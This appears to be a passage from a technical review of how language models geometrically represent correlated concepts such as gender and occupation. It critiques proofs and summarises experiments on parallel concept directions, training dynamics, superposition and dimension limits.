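In a different setting, $2^{|\mathrm{ne}(i)|}$ is an upper bound on the number of different steps a concept can have when all concepts are binary. Suppose that every combination has a positive probability in every context, the embeddings span the space, and the dependencies within each context follow the same graph. By the general criterion of Trager and colleagues, a concept's step can then depend only on the values of its neighbours. With ten binary concepts, gender has 512 counterfactual pairs.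 If occupation is its only neighbour, these pairs have at most two different steps, one for nurses and one for engineers.

The graph in this version describes dependence within a context, which may differ from dependence across the whole corpus. In the example of the hospital and building-site pages, gender and occupation are neighbours in the graph of the pooled data but not in the graph of either context.

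Another theorem of Jiang and colleagues avoids the 0/0 problem by using only contexts compatible with the words being compared. If two concepts have no path between them in the graph, fixing one doesn't change the relative probability of two words that differ only in the other. The resulting change in the embedding is therefore orthogonal to the other concept's unembedding step. The same is true of gender and occupation in the table, although they are connected. *Enfermera* is nine times as likely as *enfermero* in (⋄, ⋄), and moving to (⋄, nurse) multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. The log-odds stay at 2.2, so the change in the embedding is orthogonal to the nurses' gender step. This orthogonality is therefore not evidence that two concepts are independent.

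Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that matching log-odds in every context is a strict requirement. They also found nearly parallel steps in simulations with randomly chosen dependencies, a result the two theorems don't explain.

### When the context almost determines the concepts

*Concept Component Analysis*, the method of Liu and colleagues from January 2026, depends on a similar question about combinations that almost never occur. The theory behind it approximates the embedding by a linear mixture of single-concept log posteriors:

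$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1\mid x);\ \dots;\ \log p(z_\ell\mid x)\big]+b,$$

where each $\log p(z_i \mid x)$ stands for a list with one entry per value of concept $z_i$. This would give each binary concept its own line in the embedding space, however strongly the concepts depended on one another.

The proof starts from the joint posterior over all combinations and assumes that its entropy goes to zero. It then replaces the logarithm of the joint posterior with the sum of the logarithms of the single-concept posteriors. This step is invalid, and the corollary to Liu and colleagues' earlier theorem makes the same mistake.

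To see the size of the error, return to the context that almost certainly indicates a female nurse. Write $1-3e$ for the probability of that combination and $e$ for the probability of each of the other three. The probabilities of a man and of an engineer are both $2e$, so the approximation replaces $\log e$ for a male engineer with $2\log 2e$:

| $e$ | Entropy (bits) | Log-odds ratio | True log probability of a male engineer | Approximation |
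|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −7.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.034 | 6.9 | −6.9 | −12.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0044 | 9.2 | −9.2 | −17.0 |

The entropy vanishes as the theorem requires, but the log-odds ratio, $\log((1-3e)/e)$, grows without limit. So does the error in the last column.

A different matrix $A$ can't fix this. With four such contexts, one for each combination of gender and occupation, the interaction is as strong as either concept, and no sum of a function of gender and a function of occupation can reproduce the interaction. If the gender, occupation and interaction parts of the embedding are orthogonal and their vectors have equal length, the best such sum captures only two-thirds of the variance.

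Posteriors like this could easily occur in text. Suppose a passage has introduced a female nurse and the next word probably refers to her. If it refers to someone else, that person might be of either gender and either occupation, so the small remaining probability is spread over all four words. This gives the posterior in the example.

The theorem's other main condition, that different tokens have similar concept posteriors, also shrinks the term that carries the concepts. If that term vanishes along with the error, the log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities approaches a value that doesn't depend on the context. If this happened for all tokens, the model could hardly use the context to predict the next token.

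### Tests of Concept Component Analysis

To check the entropy assumption, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes for 27 concepts in three Pythia models. The entropy of the probes' predictions was typically 0.1 to 0.3 bits in the model with 70 million parameters, and mostly below 0.15 bits in the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion. Each probe covered only one concept, so these entropies don't measure the dependence between concepts. In the example with $e=0.01$, gender and occupation each have an entropy of 0.14 bits, and their log-odds ratio is 4.6. If the uncertainty about gender were independent of the uncertainty about occupation, the log-odds ratio would be zero even with the same entropies.

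Liu and colleagues came closer to answering the question with a simulation in which the concepts were known. They generated five binary concepts from random causal graphs with an expected ten edges, the most that five concepts can have, and trained a network with a ten-dimensional representation to predict hidden observations. Linear probes recovered the concepts with 92.3% accuracy. Liu and colleagues take this as support for a representation of the separate posteriors, since the joint posterior has 32 entries, more than the representation has dimensions. But probes can be accurate even when the representation contains some interactions between concepts. Their accuracy shows that the concepts were largely decodable, but not whether changing one concept shifted the representation by the same vector regardless of the values of the others.

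The method is designed to recover each concept's log posterior from the embeddings without labels. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a model's vectors from a small number of active features, but it applies the sparsity penalty after an approximate exponential because a log posterior of zero means that the concept value is certain, not that it is absent. In five language models, the best version's features correlated at about 0.70 to 0.80 with the outputs of supervised probes, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. The method can therefore be useful even if the theorem fails. But the evaluation, like the entropy test, matched features to concepts one at a time, so a feature for gender could score well even if its response to gender differed between nurses and engineers.

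## How training pushes concept directions together or apart

Two softmax models that make the same predictions have the same vectors up to an invertible linear map, provided that their contexts and tokens are diverse enough. Such a map can change the angles between concepts, so the predictions don't determine these angles, and the optimiser selects them. The optimiser also influences the direction in which vectors grow. If a word never follows some context, no finite vectors give it a probability of exactly zero, so the vectors keep growing throughout training. Since training stops before the fit is exact, the result also depends on what the model learns first.

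### Impossible words as a classification problem

In the latent conditional model of Jiang and colleagues, the context (female, ⋄) fixes gender and leaves occupation open. Words for men have probability zero in this context, so *enfermera* should be infinitely more likely than *enfermero*. The reverse holds in (male, ⋄). Let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the embeddings of the female and male contexts, and let $\Delta$ be the gender step for one occupation, such as $g(\textit{enfermera}) - g(\textit{enfermero})$. In a good model, $\Delta\cdot f_1$ must be very large and $\Delta\cdot f_0$ very negative.

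This is a binary classification problem, with $\Delta$ as the classifier's weight vector and the two embeddings as its training points. Theorem 4 of Jiang and colleagues concerns the loss

$$\sum_{\Delta}\Big(e^{-\Delta\cdot f_1}+e^{\Delta\cdot f_0}\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the counterfactual pairs for one concept. If the embeddings stay fixed and gradient descent trains the unembeddings, the steps for all the pairs converge to the same direction. The proof is short. The loss splits into a separate problem for each pair, every problem has the same two training points, and gradient descent on each converges to the maximum-margin direction. The theorem requires only that the two embeddings differ, but they must also not point the same way, because otherwise no vector could have a positive inner product with one and a negative inner product with the other.

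The correlation between gender and occupation does not affect this limit. In (female, ⋄), *enfermera* is nine times as likely as *ingeniera*. If the loss took this difference into account, the two gender steps would grow at different speeds but still end up pointing in the same direction.

The gender steps can become almost parallel even though the interaction term $c$ is non-zero, as the earlier log-odds ratio of 4.4 in the context (⋄, ⋄) requires. The steps are $2(a+c)$ for nurses and $2(a-c)$ for engineers, and the impossible words make the gender part $a$ grow without limit. If $c$ keeps its length and $a$ is orthogonal to it, the parallelism is 0.8 when $a$ is three times as long as $c$ and 0.98 when $a$ is ten times as long.

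Real contexts rarely rule out a gender completely, which limits this growth. If one in a thousand continuations of a text about a woman names a man, the correct log-odds are 6.9. Once the model reaches that value, lengthening the step would raise the loss.

### Why embeddings line up with unembeddings

In practice, embeddings and unembeddings train together. To study this, Jiang and colleagues first consider the loss $L = e^{-u\cdot v}$ for two vectors $u$ and $v$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $u$ with $u + \eta L v$ and $v$ with $v + \eta L u$. This multiplies the sum $u+v$ by $1+\eta L$ and the difference $u-v$ by $1-\eta L$. The sum keeps its direction and grows while the difference shrinks, so both vectors turn towards the direction of their initial sum. For example, if they start at right angles with equal lengths and the steps are very small, their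 cosine is 0.88 when the sum has doubled and 0.997 when it has grown fivefold.

Theorem 5 applies this idea to the classification problem, assuming that the gender steps and the two embeddings start out at right angles and with equal lengths. Gradient descent then makes every gender step parallel to $f_1 - f_0$, the embedding step for gender. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space roughly satisfy the starting condition, and the simulations suggest the condition isn't needed.

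The theorem helps explain why ordinary angles between concept directions are often meaningful, even though a change of coordinates could alter them without affecting the predictions. The loss is the same in all of the equivalent coordinate systems, but gradient descent tends towards one in which a concept's embedding and unembedding directions coincide.

Both theorems cover only a subproblem of next-token prediction, with one concept and two contexts, and they leave out every context in which both words of a pair are possible. They also treat each step as a vector that can move freely. But with two concepts, the same four word vectors determine both the gender steps and the occupation steps, so training one set also moves the other.

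### Contexts that leave a concept open

With several concepts, the result depends on which contexts appear in the training data. Jiang and colleagues give an example with three binary concepts, which could be gender, occupation and number (singular or plural). If the model learns only the contexts that fix gender, the word vectors form two clusters. If it learns contexts for gender and occupation, they form four clusters, but the two concepts become coupled, so the step from one occupation to the other has the same direction for singular and plural words for women, but a different direction for men. A larger set of contexts removes the coupling.

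Jiang and colleagues compare training to the forces that push charged particles apart. Four equal charges on a sphere settle at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. If the four Spanish words were at those corners, the vector from the masculine to the feminine word for "nurse" would be perpendicular to the corresponding vector for "engineer".

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) describes a result for calculating which contexts have this effect. It applies to models with at least as many dimensions as words, after very long training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The directions of the vectors then depend on which words can follow which contexts, but not on how probable each word is. The centred support matrix gives a good approximation of these directions. It starts with a row for each word and a column for each distinct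 context, with a 1 if the word can follow the context and a 0 if it can't. The average of each column is then subtracted from every entry in that column.

A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into separate patterns and measures the strength of each with a singular value. The squared length of the matching part of the word vectors is proportional to that value. In the simplest version of the Spanish example, where each kind of context occurs once, the patterns are gender, occupation and their interaction:

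| Contexts in the data | Gender | Interaction | Gender parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one concept, leave the other open | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| Fix both concepts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both kinds | 1.73 | 1 | 0.27 |

A context such as "my sister works as a" allows all the words for women and none of the words for men, so it strengthens only the gender pattern. A context that fixes both concepts separates one word from the other three, which strengthens the gender, occupation and interaction patterns equally. By this calculation, a concept gets a shared direction from contexts that leave the other concept open.

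### Orthogonal directions

When no path connects two concepts in the dependency graph, fixing one moves the embedding in a direction orthogonal to the other's unembedding step, as noted earlier. Jiang and colleagues show in a corollary that if each concept also has a single direction, shared by embeddings and unembeddings, then the two concepts' unembedding directions are orthogonal.

If the model fits the table exactly, the corollary can't apply to the four Spanish words. The two gender steps would then have inner products of 2.2 and −2.2 with the embedding of (⋄, ⋄), so they couldn't point in the same direction.

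In the simulations, however, concepts were nearly orthogonal whether or not a path connected them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this happens because a concept's embedding and unembedding steps must have a large inner product with each other. For example, by their bound, the inner product for the nurses' gender step must be at least 6.7 if the model's probabilities are all within 0.01 of the correct values, and at least 11.4 if they are within 0.001. The inner products between the steps of different concepts often have to be much smaller to fit the data, so their cosines move closer to zero as the vectors grow longer.

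### Simulations with weakly correlated concepts

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated binary concepts from random causal graphs, hid some of the values and trained a model to predict the complete combination. Each combination and each context had its own freely adjustable vector. The table gives the average cosine between the steps for one concept, among unembeddings, among embeddings and between the two:

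| Concepts | Unembeddings | Embeddings | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

Training with Adam, a more elaborate optimiser, gave similar results, with cosines among unembeddings from 0.91 to 0.996. The results also held when training included only some of the contexts. With ten concepts and at most 50 patterns of hidden values, the cosine was 0.974 among unembeddings and 0.946 among embeddings.

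The cosines fell further when some combinations of concepts never occurred. Among unembeddings, the cosine was still 0.951 with ten concepts and 0.896 with twelve, but among embeddings it fell to 0.777 and 0.551. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have needed more training, or that the additional zero probabilities pulled the vectors in other directions.

These simulations are a weak test for correlated concepts. Jiang and colleagues drew every conditional probability from the range 0.3 to 0.7, so a concept with a single parent in the graph has a correlation of at most 0.4 with that parent, and usually much less. The log-odds ratio is at most 1.7, compared with 4.4 for the Spanish words. The model also had no more dimensions than concepts. Once each concept has an independent direction, no dimension is left for a separate interaction term, so the design may favour parallel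 steps.

Jiang and colleagues then checked whether embedding and unembedding directions matched in LLaMA-2. They took sentences in two languages from translated books and compared the average difference in their embeddings with the unembedding directions of 27 concepts. The French–Spanish difference was more similar to the unembedding directions for French–Spanish and related language pairs than to those for unrelated concepts.

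A second test used pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words, such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence ending in "heavy". The average cosine between the difference in the two sentences' embeddings and the difference in the two words' unembeddings was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for mismatched ones. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average cosine of about 0.012 in magnitude, so the alignment is real but slight, and far below the 0.97 to 0.99 found in the simulations.

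### A network with an exact solution

Jiang and colleagues' theorems predict that parallelism eventually reaches 1, but in trained networks it often stops well short of that. In a small convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on Shapes3D images, the parallelism of shape didn't rise steadily and levelled off well below 1.

Yang and colleagues explain this behaviour with a simpler two-layer linear network. With gender and occupation in place of shape and colour, the inputs and targets each consist of a gender part, an occupation part and an interaction term, all orthogonal to one another. Let $v_x$ and $v_y$ be the ratio $v$ from the parallelism formula (the squared length of the interaction term divided by that of the gender part) for the inputs and targets, respectively. Yang and colleagues also assume that the output layer always has the best possible weights for the current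 hidden layer, as it would if it learned much faster than the hidden layer.

Each part of the hidden representation then grows independently of the others. If $p_x$ and $p_y$ measure a part's squared length in the inputs and the targets, its squared length $q$ in the hidden layer follows

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\, p_x p_y\, q}{(1+\gamma q)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is larger when the penalty on large output weights is weaker. Late in training $\gamma q$ is large, and the right side is approximately $2p_xp_y/(\gamma q)$. This makes $q^2$ grow in proportion to $p_x p_y t$, so $q$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_x p_y}$. The ratio of the interaction term to the gender part therefore approaches $\sqrt{v_x v_y}$, and parallelism approaches

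$$\frac{1-\sqrt{v_x v_y}}{1+\sqrt{v_x v_y}}.$$

In one of their simulations, $v_x = 0.39$ and $v_y = 0.08$. Parallelism is 0.44 in the inputs and 0.85 in the targets, and the formula gives a final value of 0.70 for the hidden layer. The final value is 1 if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction term, as in the common case of a classifier with a separate label for each concept.

Next-token prediction is less favourable to parallelism because its targets are words. Suppose each target is one of the four Spanish words, coded as 1 for the correct word and 0 for the others. The gender part and the interaction term of these targets are equally long, so $v_y = 1$. With $v_x = 0.39$ as before, the final parallelism would be only 0.23. Yang and colleagues also note that next-token targets can contain a substantial interaction term, but they expect that inputs with little interaction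 can compensate.

### Initial scale and depth

Early in training, $\gamma q$ is small and each part grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $p_x p_y$. In the simulation with $v_x = 0.39$ and $v_y = 0.08$, the interaction term grows at 0.031 times the rate of the gender part. If both start equally small, the interaction term takes about 32 times as long to reach a given size. The gender steps are almost parallel until the interaction term catches up.

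A network with very small initial weights can therefore reach a parallelism close to 1 and stay there for a long time before falling to 0.70. Yang and colleagues prove that, when $v_x v_y < 1$ and parallelism starts below its final value, the maximum parallelism approaches 1 as the initial scale goes to zero and approaches the final value as the scale grows. Each tenfold reduction in the initial scale adds about the same amount of time near 1. High parallelism in a trained model may therefore be temporary, even if it looks stable throughout a training run.

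Depth matters too. If every layer amplifies a given part by the same factor, the ratio of the interaction term to the gender part in the last of $L$ hidden layers approaches

$$v_x^{1/(L+1)}\; v_y^{L/(L+1)}.$$

The targets have more influence in deeper networks. With the same $v_x$ and $v_y$, the final parallelism is 0.70 with one hidden layer, 0.80 with four and 0.83 with nine, and it can't exceed the targets' 0.85. Depth lowers parallelism when the interaction is stronger in the targets than in the inputs. With the four words as targets, nine hidden layers would lower it from 0.23 to 0.05.

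Yang and colleagues checked these predictions in small residual networks trained on red and blue cubes and spheres from Shapes3D. Averaged over 20 random seeds, the maximum parallelism decreased with the size of the initial weights, and the final parallelism was higher in deeper networks and in later layers of the same network. Because the targets had little interaction, the experiments tested only the case in which depth helps.

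### The effect of nonlinearities

Most networks apply a nonlinear function after each linear layer, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Yang and colleagues prove that in infinitely wide two-layer networks, ReLU multiplies parallelism by a factor between 0 and 1, so it cannot make the gender steps more parallel. The same is true of the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve.

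With the error function, the final parallelism is close to that of the linear network, while with ReLU it depends much more on the inputs and less on the targets. For example, targets with no interaction term guarantee a final parallelism of 1 in a linear network. With ReLU and two equally strong concepts, they guarantee it only if $v_x$ is at most 1. Yang and colleagues' formula implies that the gender steps end up at right angles when $v_x$ is about 3.5 and approach opposite directions as $v_x$ goes to infinity.

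To test the first result in large models, Yang and colleagues removed the nonlinearity from one block and measured parallelism right after it. In DINOv3, an image model, this raised or preserved the parallelism of shape in every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, they studied 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. The average cosine between the steps for different word pairs rose for all 18 concepts, from a mean of 0.207 to 0.242. Linear probe accuracy on new word pairs rose from 94.4% to 95.3% on average, and fell only for French and Spanish.

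The improvements were consistent but small, and most of the misalignment in Gemma remained. The experiment also measured the immediate effect of a nonlinearity in a trained model, so it doesn't test the theory of how parallelism changes during training.

None of these results covers correlated concepts directly, because the theory assumes that all four combinations are equally common. The equations for the different parts separate only because gender, occupation and their product are uncorrelated in balanced data. With the proportions in the Spanish table, the parts no longer grow independently. The theory explains the effect of an interaction in the inputs or targets, but not the effect of unequal sampling.

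### Which distinctions the model learns first

Zhao and Thrampoulidis provide a way to study unequal sampling. They fit the centred support matrix with products of word vectors and context vectors, using squared error in place of cross-entropy. If the vectors start out small and aligned with the patterns in the matrix, each pattern stays close to zero for a while and then rises quickly to full strength. This rise happens at a time proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the pattern's singular value, so the model learns the strongest patterns first. Small random starting vectors gave similar results in their experiments. They have no proof for cross-entropy, but the singular values grew in the same order.

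A two-layer transformer trained on sentences about organisms distinguished animals from plants by epoch 20, but it learned finer categories, such as animals that live in water, only between epochs 40 and 200.

Another experiment used images of handwritten digits, with 100 examples for each of two common classes and ten for each of two rare ones. The network first learned to tell the common classes apart, then began to recognise the rare classes, and finally learned to tell the rare classes apart.

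The Spanish words have the same structure if every context determines the next word. Take 20 contexts, of which nine end in *enfermera*, nine in *ingeniero*, one in *enfermero* and one in *ingeniera*. These are the proportions in the table. The formula of Zhao and Thrampoulidis for common and rare classes then gives three patterns:

| Pattern | Words it separates | Singular value | Relative learning time |
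|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the concepts | *enfermera* from *ingeniero* | 3 | 0.33 |
| Interaction | the two common words from the two rare ones | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| Difference of the concepts | *enfermero* from *ingeniera* | 1 | 1 |

Zhao and Thrampoulidis don't discuss correlated concepts, so this application is only an illustration, but it agrees with the earlier example of two concepts with a correlation of 0.8. The sum of those concepts has nine times the variance of their difference. Singular values are proportional to the square root of the variance, so their ratio is three to one.

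When the model has learned only the sum, *enfermera* and *ingeniero* are at opposite ends of a line and the two rare words are together in the middle. The gender steps for nurses and engineers are perfectly parallel, but they lie along the same line as the occupation steps, so any movement towards women is also a movement towards nurses. High parallelism at this stage would therefore not show that the concepts are separate.

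The average gender step and the average occupation step still coincide after the model learns the interaction, while the parallelism of gender falls to −0.20. The two averages take different directions only once the model learns the difference pattern, which takes three times as long to learn as the sum. At the end of training, their cosine is still 0.5 and the parallelism of gender is −0.06. The parallelism is this low because these contexts always fix both concepts, which produces a strong interaction.

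Reweighting the examples can remove the delay. Zhao and Thrampoulidis prove that if errors on common classes count for less in proportion to their frequency, all the patterns have equal singular values and the model learns them at the same time. In the Spanish example, each context that ends in a common word would get one-ninth of the weight. The cosine between the average gender and occupation steps would then fall from 0.5 to 0. The parallelism of gender would also be 0, so reweighting would remove the overlap between the concepts but not their interaction.

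## Correlated concepts when dimensions are scarce

For the four Spanish words, a model learns the pattern that distinguishes gender from occupation last, and a model with too few dimensions may never learn it. Language models have far fewer dimensions than words, and probably fewer than concepts, so some distinctions must share dimensions or be lost.

### Two concepts in one dimension

Suppose a model must compress two standardised concepts (mean 0, variance 1) with a correlation of 0.8 into a single number, from which a linear decoder reconstructs both. The rescaled sum $(c_1+c_2)/\sqrt2$ has a variance of 1.8, and the rescaled difference has a variance of 0.2. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the linear compression with the smallest squared error, therefore stores the sum, which preserves 90% of the total variance. Storing $c_1$ alone would preserve only 82%, because it captures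 all of the variance of $c_1$ but 64% of the variance of $c_2$.

With the concepts coded as +1 and −1 as before, the decoder's best estimate of either one is $(c_1+c_2)/2$. This is exact for *enfermera* and *ingeniero* but 0 for both *enfermero* and *ingeniera*, so the model can't distinguish a male nurse from a female engineer. The entire 10% error comes from the 10% of words that go against the stereotype.

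An extra dimension helps a model separate two correlated concepts only if no other concept accounts for more variance. If there is a third standardised concept that is uncorrelated with the other two, a two-dimensional model keeps the third concept and the sum of the correlated pair, but loses the pair's difference. The variance along the difference direction is $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the pair's correlation, so the more strongly two concepts are correlated, the less a model gains from telling them apart.

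However, scarcity might also favour separate directions. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that when a vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions, the best representation builds tokens from reusable directions for the attributes they share. For example, the masculine and feminine words for 20 occupations can take up 39 dimensions if their vectors are unrestricted, but they need only 20 if gender has one shared direction.

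The argument has only a proof sketch, and a shortage of dimensions doesn't always remove the interaction term first. Under squared error, a model with too few dimensions drops the weakest pattern. In the earlier example where every context determines the next word, the weakest pattern was the difference of the concepts, so a two-dimensional model would drop the difference and keep the interaction. But in the balanced example where some contexts leave one concept open, the interaction was weakest, so a two-dimensional model would drop it and keep a separate direction for each concept.

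### Toy models of superposition

Linear compression can't keep more independent features than it has dimensions, but a nonlinear decoder sometimes can. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with small networks that compress a vector of features $x$ and reconstruct it as

$$\hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. When features are sparse enough, the network stores more of them than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal, which is called superposition. An active feature then changes the values read out for other features. The ReLU and a negative bias remove some of this interference.

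Elhage and colleagues used sets of features that are always active together but have independent values to study correlation. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the network made the members of each pair orthogonal. With three pairs in two dimensions, it placed the members of each pair side by side. Features that are never active together tended to point in opposite directions, since the ReLU can then set the inactive feature's negative reading to zero.

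This arrangement suits gender and occupation well. In this kind of model, the features "female" and "male" never occur together, and neither do "nurse" and "engineer". If each pair has its own axis, with its two features pointing in opposite directions, two dimensions are enough to reconstruct all four features perfectly, however strongly gender and occupation are correlated.

A larger network stored two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. The features within each set had nearly orthogonal directions because they shared dimensions with unrelated features from the other set, so almost all the overlap was between sets.

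Correlated features merged when superposition was not effective enough to keep them separate. In an experiment with three pairs, no pair merged when the features were active less than about 5% of the time. One pair merged at roughly 5–15%, two at 15–20%, and all three at 25–50%. A merged pair shared the direction of its principal component, as in the linear case. The merging was due to the features' density, not to a stronger correlation, since the correlation within a pair falls slightly from about 0.74 at 5% to 0.60 at 50%. When features are dense, those from different pairs are more often active together, which makes superposition less effective.

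Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, distinguish two reasons for sharing dimensions. Unrelated features may share them because they rarely occur together, which they call incidental interference. Related features may share them because the overlap reflects a real relationship, which they call structural interference. The usual measure of how many dimensions a feature occupies,

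$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

doesn't tell a merged pair from an opposite one. It gives each feature half a dimension in both cases, but only the merged pair loses the difference between its members.

### Interference that helps

The toy models treat interference mostly as noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that with realistic correlations it can be useful. They split the reconstruction of feature $i$ into two parts:

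$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference. If the features' covariance matrix has rank at most $m$, the number of dimensions, a linear autoencoder can reconstruct the features perfectly. The interference then equals the part of each feature missing from its own signal.

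To test this on real text, Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia articles. They divided the text into overlapping chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each feature was one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words like "the", and had the value 1 if the word occurred in the chunk and 0 if it didn't. This gave about 1.6 million training examples with known features and natural correlations.

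With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning, in groups such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Suppressing interference with a ReLU requires a vector of length about 1 for every stored feature, so the total squared length is close to the number of features. A projection onto $m$ dimensions has a total squared length of only $m$. Weight decay therefore favours using the correlations, especially when there are few dimensions.

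The directions for the names of the months formed a circle, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same texts. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, no two of these directions were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ (share of variance explained) of 0.98. The direction for "December" was close to that for "Christmas" and helped to reconstruct it. When all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancelled.

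The network relied heavily on context to reconstruct words related to the Beatles. When the input contained only one of these words, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages the $R^2$ was above 0.5, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". The ReLU and the negative bias kept the network from reconstructing "Beatles" in similar passages without the word. But because it relies on context, the network can reconstruct "mbar", a unit of pressure, near words like "barometric" but not in an unusual context.

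Language models also represent months in a circle and related words in clusters. Prieto and colleagues reproduced both in a small transformer trained to predict which words had already appeared in a passage. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) noted that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, and derived the circle from this symmetry. Their predictions matched large language models. The circle persisted at moderate embedding dimension even after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to a latent variable that controls the co-occurrence statistics.

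A circle doesn't prove that correlation shaped the representation, though. Prieto and colleagues also found circles in a network that needed sines and cosines to add numbers modulo 113, even though no two numbers were correlated in its training data.

### How many dimensions are enough?

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies classifiers instead of autoencoders, and classification is closer to next-token prediction. Latent variables $z$ produce an observation, and the true label probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(W^*z)$. The model computes an $m$-dimensional representation $h(z)$ and predicts $\mathrm{softmax}(U h(z))$. The effective number of latents, $n'$, is the rank of $W^*$ after subtracting its average row from every row. It counts the independent ways the latents can change the true label probabilities.

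If $m \ge n'$, every model with the lowest possible loss has

$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z), \qquad UA = W^*,$$

where $\nu(z)$ has no effect on the predictions. This extends the linear identifiability result for softmax models by comparing the model with the true latents. The threshold $n'$ doesn't depend on correlation. Gender and occupation need two dimensions whether their correlation is 0 or 0.996, and with two dimensions the optimal representation keeps both.

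The theorem assumes that each latent affects the log-odds of the labels additively, which excludes an interaction between gender and occupation. If their log-odds ratio varies between contexts, the interaction counts as a third latent and $n'$ rises to 3.

If $m < n'$, the optimal representation is generically nonlinear, meaning that it is linear only by special coincidence. A linear map to too few dimensions sends some latent values with different true predictions to the same point. Zhou and Klindt prove the result by showing that such a map could be optimal only if the model gave every label the same probability everywhere, but in that case a better linear map always exists.

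The Spanish words show what the distortion looks like. Let $z_1$ be half the log-odds of a woman and $z_2$ half the log-odds of a nurse, with gender and occupation independent in each context. Place *enfermera* at 1, *ingeniero* at −1 and the other two words at 0 on a line. The best one-dimensional embedding is then

$$h = 2\,\mathrm{artanh}\!\left(\frac{\tanh z_1+\tanh z_2}{2}\right).$$

If the next word is equally likely to name a nurse or an engineer, raising the probability that it names a woman from 0.50 to 0.88 moves the embedding by 0.80. The same increase moves the embedding by 1.56 if the word names a nurse with probability 0.98. The effect of gender on the embedding depends on occupation even though the two are independent within each context.

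Zhou and Klindt prove four main results, which differ in the dependence they allow:

| Result | Main conditions | Can the latents be correlated? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear representation | $m \ge n'$ | Yes, if they vary in every direction |
| Nonlinear optimum | $m < n'$ | Yes, if they have a positive, continuous density over some region |
| Recovery of sparse latents | $m \ge n'$, few latents active at once, spark condition | Yes |
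| One neuron per latent | $m = n'$, non-negative activations, minimal energy | Only through the label |

The first three results apply when the latents come first and determine the label, and they allow any distribution of the latents that meets their conditions. The second doesn't cover binary concepts, which have no density. The last result applies when the label comes first, and it requires the latents to be independent given the label. In an experiment that relaxed this requirement, with five latents and five dimensions, a correlation of 0.5 between latents within each class lowered the average correlation between matched neurons and latents only from 0.994 to 0.968.

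To test the threshold, Zhou and Klindt trained models on 64 labels and eight effective latents, with representations of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 dimensions. They compared a linear encoder with a nonlinear network, using ten random seeds and three latent distributions: exponential, Gaussian and uniform on a sphere. With 2, 4 or 6 dimensions, the nonlinear encoder always had the lower KL divergence from the true predictions, and the gap narrowed as the number of dimensions approached eight. With 8 or 10 dimensions, the divergence was close to zero for both encoders.

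The results fit the theory, but none of the three distributions had correlated latents, and all eight latents mattered equally. The experiment therefore confirms where the threshold is, but does not show which distinctions a model with too few dimensions loses when concepts are correlated.

### More latents than dimensions

The sparse recovery result applies when there are more latents than dimensions but the labels depend on only $n'$ linear combinations of the latents. Let $A^*$ be the matrix that computes these combinations, and suppose that at most $k$ latents are non-zero at once. The spark condition requires that $A^*$ map no non-zero vector with at most $2k$ non-zero entries to zero. Two different latent vectors with at most $k$ non-zero entries each therefore always produce different combinations. A model with at least $n'$ dimensions also has this property, so finding the sparsest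 explanation of its representation recovers every latent.

Even for $k=1$, the condition rules out two latents sharing a line. For example, if $A^*$ kept only the sum of gender and occupation, it would send the vector (1, −1) to zero. So the theorem assumes that concepts have different directions in $A^*$ and proves that the model keeps them different. Correlation makes the condition harder to meet, because concepts that tend to be active together raise $k$, and $A^*$ needs at least $2k$ rows.

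In a simulation with 16 latents and eight dimensions, sparse regression recovered the latents almost perfectly when given the matrix, while ordinary linear regression explained about half of their variance. Dictionary learning, which must find the directions without labels, reached an average correlation of about 0.86 when one latent was active at a time and did notably worse with two or three. Zhou and Klindt chose the active latents at random, so this test didn't include correlated concepts either.

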